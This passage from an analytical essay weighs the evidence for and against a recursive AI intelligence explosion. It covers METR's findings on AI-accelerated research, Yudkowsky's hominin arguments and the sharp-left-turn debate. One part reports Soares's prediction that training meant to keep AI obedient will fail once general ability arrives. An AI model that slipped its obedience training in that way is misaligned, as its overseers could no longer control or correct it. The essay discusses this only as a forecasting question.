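We can also apply the rule to El Louadi's sixty years. If each year is a trial, the chance of an explosion in the next year is 1 in 62. After n failures, the chance of at least one explosion in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), so the chance over the next twenty years is 20/81, or about 25 percent. Using months instead of years as trials gives almost the same answer. Sixty years without an explosion are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, even if we count the 1970s, when no computer could have contributed much to AI research.

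### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but his argument doesn't rely on the absence of past ones. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, and gives reasons to expect growth to slow long before that point.

One reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face the same trend because the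 remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

The usual reply is that researchers can improve faster than their problems get harder. Suppose AI does research twice as fast each time its ability doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. How long later doublings take depends on how much more work each one requires than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
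|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 times | 18 months | 113 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but growth speeds up in the first and nearly stops in the last. Thorstad's examples show that research gets harder. To rule out an explosion, he would also need to show that the difficulty grows faster than AI researchers improve.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks it does. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop in AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He acknowledges that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

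Thorstad next argues that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a job can be done ten times faster and the rest can't be sped up, the whole job goes only 5.3 times faster. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the job would go only ten times faster. For AI research, the slow part might be building chip factories or waiting for experiments to finish. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and more would be possible if someone found a way to speed up part of the remaining tenth.

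Physics also sets limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing in more of them makes chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are serious obstacles to improving today's chips, but they matter less for improving software, and no one knows how far above human ability the physical limit on intelligence is.

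Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether such gains count as linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with Elo ratings. The loop also depends on how much research a machine does, and a machine that runs twice as fast can do more research in a day without being any more intelligent.

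Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

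Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If the system does the work itself, optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, I grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I².

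To support this assumption, he supposes that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of computer chips. But Thorstad points out that chips kept up this pace only because research effort kept increasing, so improvements were getting harder to make.

His objection refutes that particular argument for singular growth, but it doesn't show how hard it is for AI systems to improve AI, because AI systems did hardly any of the work on chips. There is now some direct evidence of how hard that is.

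### AI as the newest part of the record

AI software has improved quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a given level of ability needs about a sixth as much computing power as it did a year earlier. At that rate, efficiency doubles in under five months.

Fast growth need not be self-driven, and for years this growth mostly wasn't. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people wrote the code for the company's first systems. From 2023, chatbots supplied short snippets for people to copy. Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, have written whole files only since 2025.

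The most direct evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

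METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

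Even so, the finding counters part of El Louadi's case. He wrote in November 2025 that AI progress showed no sign of speeding itself up. He also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual gains on MMLU, an exam for AI systems, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

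### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles the speed of progress, it may be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works this out in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

First, progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If software had accounted for half to two-thirds of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

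Second, better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to raise output two to three times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help needed keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold gain, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

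The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the first two steps imply that researchers get only about three times as much done. A survey at OpenAI also points to a smaller gain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If agents made everyone ten times as productive, a team could in principle give up 90 percent of its people and still get as much done. The survey question was hypothetical and the respondents worked at a different company, but their answers are a reason to treat the tenfold figure with caution.

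Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment just as seriously and stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Thorstad's obstacles have already stopped the process. But METR's finding covers only about the next year, while Thorstad's argument is about growth over many orders of magnitude.

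### What people still do

OpenAI reports that agents are taking over more of its research work, though unevenly. In its November 2026 report, it estimated that agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

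*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. This uneven performance is how Thorstad's bottlenecks would look in practice. OpenAI had already warned in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort. At that time, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene at least once.

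Naam argues that such difficulties do not show up in benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside companies with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times those measured at OpenAI and 41 times those measured at Google. Progress on tidy tasks, which METR measured at Anthropic, may therefore overstate progress on real research.

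People also still decide what to work on. OpenAI says that its researchers set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and choose whether to scale up a system, and that high-level planning is a tiny part of what its agents produce. In interviews with the company, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind its model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about training for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So El Louadi's observation that people invent all the important advances was becoming out of date a year after he made it.

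### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Research taste, the ability to pick good problems and experiments, is one of the main things people still contribute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part that concerns experiments by giving AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

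Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions. The human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

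That weakens the bottleneck argument, because choosing experiments twice as well has about the same effect as running them on a machine twice as fast. If the trend continued and held for research at leading companies, one forecasting model's median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

A second measurement in the same study showed no acceleration. Models were reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts' results, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The problems also had quick, clear feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose them in advance, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying.

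Less structured work may be harder for AI. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that their edge over AI in ideas would last. An agent with poor judgment could still speed up a research programme that someone else designed, but it might not find the new approach needed when its researchers run out of ideas.

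### What would show that growth had become self-driven

An AI system can get better at many tasks without getting better at improving AI. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate the thing being improved from the process that improves it, as Yudkowsky does. They call this process the "improver", and they count self-improvement as recursive only when the improver gets better too. They also ask whether the feedback that guides each change comes from people, test results or other AI systems.

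AI companies today partly meet this standard. Their agents write code for the process that trains the next model, so the improver is changed deliberately, as no brain's design ever was. But people choose the goals, make the main decisions, and pay for more computing power each year. METR's estimate suggests that the self-driven part of the growth has become large at one company.

A one-time speed-up would not show a continuing loop. Suppose a company kept its staff and computing power fixed and measured how long it took to make the same proportional improvement with each new model. If the time fell from eight months to six and then to four and a half, each model would be speeding up work on the next by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If it fell from eight months to six and then stayed at six, AI would have made research faster without starting a runaway process.

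No company has published such an experiment. Computing power has grown alongside the use of agents, and companies keep hiring, so outsiders have to separate their effects statistically. A company could get a partial answer more easily by giving some teams the newest model and others last year's, then comparing their progress.

It also matters whether gains extend beyond benchmarks. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines whether rates of discovery in general, including new inventions and more efficient algorithms, began to rise faster around January 2026. A clear acceleration would be good evidence that AI is speeding up useful research. It would not by itself show whether AI or people were responsible, since people using better tools could produce the same effect.

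The human contribution that is hardest to measure is the choice of research questions. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to work under human supervision. A company with such a system could measure this contribution by letting the system choose some of the questions and people choose the rest, with equal computing power for both. If the system's choices led to improvements at least as large as those from people's choices, and each new version chose better than the last, people would no longer be driving the growth.

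## The argument that the human leap foretells a machine leap

Other writers see the rise of humans as a preview of what AI could do. They argue that if changes to an ape's brain could let its descendants reach the Moon, improvements to an AI system might produce a similar leap in far less time.

### What a mind gains by improving itself

Yudkowsky (2013) gives a detailed version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve that same ability. Growth dies out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and sustains itself if each leads to more than one.

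His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, just above the 1 needed to sustain the reaction, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return and the length of each round, Ord's generation time.

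| Return on self-improvement | What Yudkowsky expects |
|---|---|
| k below 1 | A "fizzle": problems get harder faster than AI gets better, and progress stalls |
| k slightly above 1 | A "combustion": AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, as Hanson expects |
| k well above 1, with short delays | An "explosion": one system improves itself far beyond human ability |

Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about minds. For that he turns to hominins.

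### What he infers from hominin brains

Suppose a mutation improves the human brain's wiring so that it can do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and leave more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky concludes that better designs made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more light that their total bill rises.

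Brains also grew only three- or fourfold while ability rose enormously. That counts against the idea that each equal step in intelligence takes many times more computing power than the last.

He also sees no signs that progress slowed. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had been getting much harder to find, the later stage should have taken far longer. He admits this comparison is crude, because the two stages may not have brought equal gains.

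Population genetics gives him a better argument. If a new mutation gives its carriers a proportion s more surviving offspring, then

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

where N is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the time rises to 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. So if each improvement to the brain had become much less valuable than the one before, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

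As hominins came to compete more with their brains, selection on brains probably grew stronger, which could explain why later growth was faster. Yudkowsky infers only that a given amount of selection kept producing about as much improvement as before, or slightly more.

### Why a machine would rise faster

Natural selection improved hominin brains without any deliberate effort by the hominins themselves. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if each improvement were just as hard to make but the mind made the improvements itself.

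A made-up example shows how much this depends on the return. Ability and total effort both start at 1. In one case, outsiders add one unit of effort a year for ten years, and in the other the mind adds effort each year in proportion to its own ability.

| How ability depends on total effort | Ability after ten years of outside effort | Ability after ten years of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ability = total effort | 11 | About 22,000 |
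| Ability = 1 + ln(total effort) | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Self-improvement makes an enormous difference if effort keeps paying off at the same rate, but very little if results grow only with the logarithm of effort. Yudkowsky's argument depends on hominin evolution being closer to the first case.

No brain has redesigned itself, but an AI could add processors and improve its own algorithms. Yudkowsky expects most of the gain to come from algorithms, because an AI can change its software without waiting years for a new chip factory. In the reactor analogy, changing software this way would remove most of the delay.

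He also thinks human civilization is easier to outdo than its size implies. Counting every synapse of seven billion people gives about 10²⁶ operations per second. But most people aren't researchers, and researchers spend years in school first and share ideas slowly. He suspects a well-funded project could buy as much computing power as people effectively apply to any one research problem.

He therefore predicts that a mind improving itself without outside help will either stall or start improving rapidly. Few would improve slowly for long, because steady progress would soon bring them to the level at which progress becomes fast.

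### How much weight the skulls can bear

The genetic argument concerns returns in offspring, but a self-improving machine needs returns in ability, and one can be large while the other is small. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of his century, had only one child. The opposite case, in which a tiny advantage in ability brings many more offspring, would weaken Yudkowsky's argument more. If the cleverest suitor wins most of the mates, brains can keep growing even as each improvement adds less and less ability. Yudkowsky accepts that any such contest would make hominin evolution a poorer guide to machines.

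We can't tell from fossils which row of the table hominins belonged in, because fossils show brain volume rather than ability. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between us and *Australopithecus* lies in how the brain works. His strongest conclusion is therefore only that improvement did not become drastically harder before brains reached their present size. Brain size has shown no clear upward trend in the 300,000 years since, and he accepts that the benefits of more thinking may have levelled off.

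His other evidence against falling returns is that one species got so far ahead of the rest. If each advance had been much harder than the last, he argues, other species should have been catching up. He compares this to poison, which many animals have. But humans did have close competitors. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago, and the gap looks so wide today partly because our nearest rivals are gone.

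Yudkowsky also uses the timing of human evolution to predict how quickly engineers will improve AI. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, then less than two million to reach *Homo sapiens*. Because engineers can plan ahead, unlike natural selection, he would be astonished if they needed 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. This assumes that AI develops along roughly the same path as human intelligence, which it hasn't so far. AI systems have solved open mathematical problems while still needing help with long, untidy projects, so they have never had the same mix of abilities as *Homo erectus*.

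### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares expects a leap that needs no self-improvement. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some AI system will begin to do well in fields far from anything in its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Humans are his precedent, because they reached the Moon without having been bred for rocket engineering.

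His explanation is that very different tasks reward the same general habits of accurate thinking. A system that trains on enough of these tasks will eventually pick up those habits, which will then work almost everywhere. He points out that people far outperform other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds.

Soares also predicts that training meant to keep the system obedient will fail after the turn. By analogy, natural selection gave our ancestors appetites that led them to reproduce, but people invented contraception once they could think for themselves. Soares's prediction is part of a separate dispute about safety. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, traces part of that dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

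Soares argues that the human leap was sudden, citing records such as the speed, altitude and cargo that animals can manage in flight, which people now beat by a wide margin. But people gained that lead in the past century or so, long after their brains had stopped growing. The sudden rise was in what societies could do with accumulated knowledge. A brain that evolved without aircraft could still design them, so general ability can lie unused for a very long time, but that is different from an individual mind suddenly mastering many fields.

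His prediction is also hard to test in advance. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't specify those thresholds. He concedes that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until the turn happens.

### Christiano: what selection favoured may have changed

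The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains the human leap differently. According to the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*, his argument comes from a 2018 blog post, and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, named it in 2020.

A chimpanzee gains little from being able to do science or pass on techniques, so natural selection hardly favoured those abilities in its ancestors. Fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them, but those changes would not have spread unless they benefited the individuals that had them. Selection also doesn't favour a change because it will help descendants thousands of generations later. When these abilities began to bring an advantage, hominins could improve at them quickly because the easy improvements were still available.

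AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes an AI much more useful, they have every reason to adopt it as soon as they find it, so few easy improvements should go unused. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, but still quickly. He forecasts that world output will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years.

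In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late. The student learns it unusually fast, having already picked up much of the necessary thinking from years of physics. A chart of the student's algebra would show a sudden jump, even though their physics improved steadily, because they had not been trying to learn algebra before.

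### Could developers miss something simple too?

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds this plausible but far from conclusive. He considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- **It isn't useful to them yet (40 percent).** Culture may pay off only in animals that already have strong general and social skills.
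- **Selection doesn't directly favour it (45 percent).** Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and a speaker who shares something useful may get nothing back.
- **It is too complex (15 percent).** Chimpanzees may lack abilities that language and teaching require.

Only the second reason supports Christiano. If culture suddenly becomes useful when other skills reach a certain level, steady selection for culture would still produce a jump. Copying could work this way. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches an average of ten people, including the first, before it is lost. At 95 percent the average is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. Small gains in accuracy therefore bring larger and larger gains in how long knowledge lasts. The simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues had a similar threshold.

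One commenter objected that some skills are harder to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to imitate than building a house, so as copying improves, skills might cross the threshold one at a time, and the total could rise gradually.

Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement promptly. Mainstream AI research dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea while computers keep getting more powerful, finding it later can cause a larger jump than finding it earlier would have. Since training shapes most of what goes on inside a neural network, developers may also reward whatever is easy to measure and produce the general ability they wanted only by accident. Ngo gave a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all simple, powerful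 changes to their AI systems.

Shah thinks this misses the main point. Even clumsy developers evaluate their systems by how useful they are, whereas natural selection never rewarded progress towards civilization. He and Ngo tried to isolate their disagreement by imagining someone breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilization. Shah expects the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a similar leap.

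Yudkowsky has also given Christiano a different reply, which is that whatever selection was favouring, a limited number of genetic changes turned a chimpanzee-like brain into one that could learn nuclear physics, so designs with such wide abilities exist and are close to much less capable ones. This is good evidence that a small change can have wide effects. It doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change all at once, since they may be approaching general ability by a different route.

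### Pope: learning that died with each brain

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to culture, which let humans pass some of what they learned to the next generation. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, because their genes pass on almost none of it.

He estimates the effect with a short calculation. If a brain makes two small learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one update to the genes. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, about 120,000 updates are passed on, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

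That number depends on guesses. At one part in a million, culture would be about 1,200 times as fast as genes, and at one part in a billion it would be no faster. The calculation also treats a brain's update as equal to a generation of selection, although the two have no common unit. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. The general point holds even if these guesses are far off, because recorded history shows that culture can change far faster than genes.

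According to Pope, AI training has no comparable waste left to remove. A developer who copied evolution would run billions of learning steps, delete the resulting model, slightly adjust the design and begin again. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run and use much smaller models to choose the settings. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

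Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but they also use much more computing power each time. If each model uses four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest, so saving all their work would help only a little, far less than 100,000-fold.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AI systems take over AI research or because they gather their own new data. An AI that ran its own biology experiments, for example, might learn much faster than human biologists. He expects progress by either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture. But he objects to using human evolution as evidence for either, since it sped up for a reason that does not apply to AI.

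### Does anyone know what culture did?

Jan Kulveit disputes that explanation in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Many animals learn from their parents. He argues that if passing on some learning were enough to start rapid progress, many species should have built civilizations.

Pope replied in the discussion of Kulveit's post that other animals pass on only a roughly fixed amount of knowledge, so it doesn't build up over generations. Humans could keep adding to what they passed on. This is a reasonable distinction, but it doesn't explain why only humans began to accumulate knowledge, or why hominins copied basic stone tools for over a million years while adding very little.

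Kulveit suggests that the kind of information may have mattered more than the amount. A telephone wire that carries one voice call can carry far more data with a modem at each end, and symbolic language might have improved communication between brains in a similar way. If so, the human leap came from a better method, and AI researchers could still find one. But he also says that even if Pope's argument fails, that doesn't make human evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn. Without knowing what caused the human leap, we can't tell whether the same cause is present in AI development.

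Others question whether the gain from sharing knowledge is used up. In 2013, Yudkowsky considered whether the human leap might be a one-time benefit, since a species that already has language can't gain by acquiring it again. He answered that people may have barely crossed the threshold of being able to share knowledge. Schools can't reliably turn students into Einsteins, but a machine could copy a complete skill to thousands of other machines. Printing also led to large gains long after speech and writing, which would be odd if the first step had brought almost all the benefit. He grants, though, that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

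Today's AI may also lose more of what it learns than Pope allows. Genewein and colleagues describe current models' parameters as fixed after training. A model can work something out during a task, but that insight is lost when the task ends unless someone stores it or uses it to train a later model. This resembles an animal dying without teaching its young. Nobody has measured how much useful learning is lost this way, and much of it must be repetitive because so many copies of the same model do similar work.

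### Three routes of improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three types, each with a counterpart in human evolution.

| Route | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Changes to genes | Changes to code, training methods and chips |
| Memetic, meaning through culture | Books, tools and teaching | Papers, proofs, software and training data that AI systems produce |
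| Cooperative | Division of labour | AI agents that specialise and put the resources they save into further growth |

Genetic change has been slow in people, and human gains since *Homo sapiens* appeared have come mostly from culture and cooperation. AI systems can alter their code quickly, so Genewein and colleagues think the equivalent of genetic change could matter much more for them.

The cultural route has already worked in a narrow domain. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. Cooperation is harder to judge. It lets people specialise, and Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. But groups of AI agents today gain mostly by working in parallel and specialise very little.

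This division explains why Pope and Yudkowsky read the same history differently. Pope mainly discusses whether AI could repeat the one-time gain from the cultural route. Yudkowsky expects the largest gains to come from a mind deliberately changing its own design, which no animal has done. History therefore provides several examples of cultural and cooperative improvement but no test of the route he considers most powerful.

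The three routes can also work together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a loop of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without one program rewriting itself. Each round only has to increase the capacity for the next.

Genewein and colleagues think any of these loops could stall for lack of good feedback. The rules always determined who had won AlphaZero's games, but there may be no quick way to test whether a system's new theory or research plan is good.

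### What would favour each side

Fast AI progress alone would not settle the argument, because Christiano and Pope both think it could happen. For example, METR's finding that AI is speeding up development at Anthropic fits both Pope's first route and Yudkowsky's self-improving machine. The two sides make different predictions about how progress will happen.

| Disputed fact | Would favour a sudden leap | Would favour smoother progress |
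|---|---|---|
| Whether better thinking keeps paying off | Equal improvements take less and less time when staff and computing power stay fixed | They take as long as before, or longer |
| Whether general ability arrives all at once | One new model masters many fields for which it had no special training | Each field improves when developers add data and practice for it |
| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Agents rewarded for building on one another's knowledge still improve in a sudden jump | They improve gradually from the start |
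| Whether AI wastes most of what it learns | Progress speeds up many times over when models keep and share what they learn in use | It speeds up only slightly |
| Whether developers overlook simple changes | They find a simple method that would have transformed much older systems | Important gains keep coming from many small changes |

Researchers could run the culture test in a simulation, which would be much faster than breeding monkeys. They could give artificial agents steady rewards for passing on useful knowledge and track how much the group accumulates. A jump would support Ngo's suspicion that culture has a natural threshold, though the result might depend on how the researchers designed the agents.

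The test about wasted learning is closer to being carried out, because companies already want models that learn on the job. They could compare two groups of otherwise identical systems, letting only one group keep what it learns from one task to the next. If that group soon solved problems the other could not, Pope would have underestimated how much AI still has to gain from something like culture.
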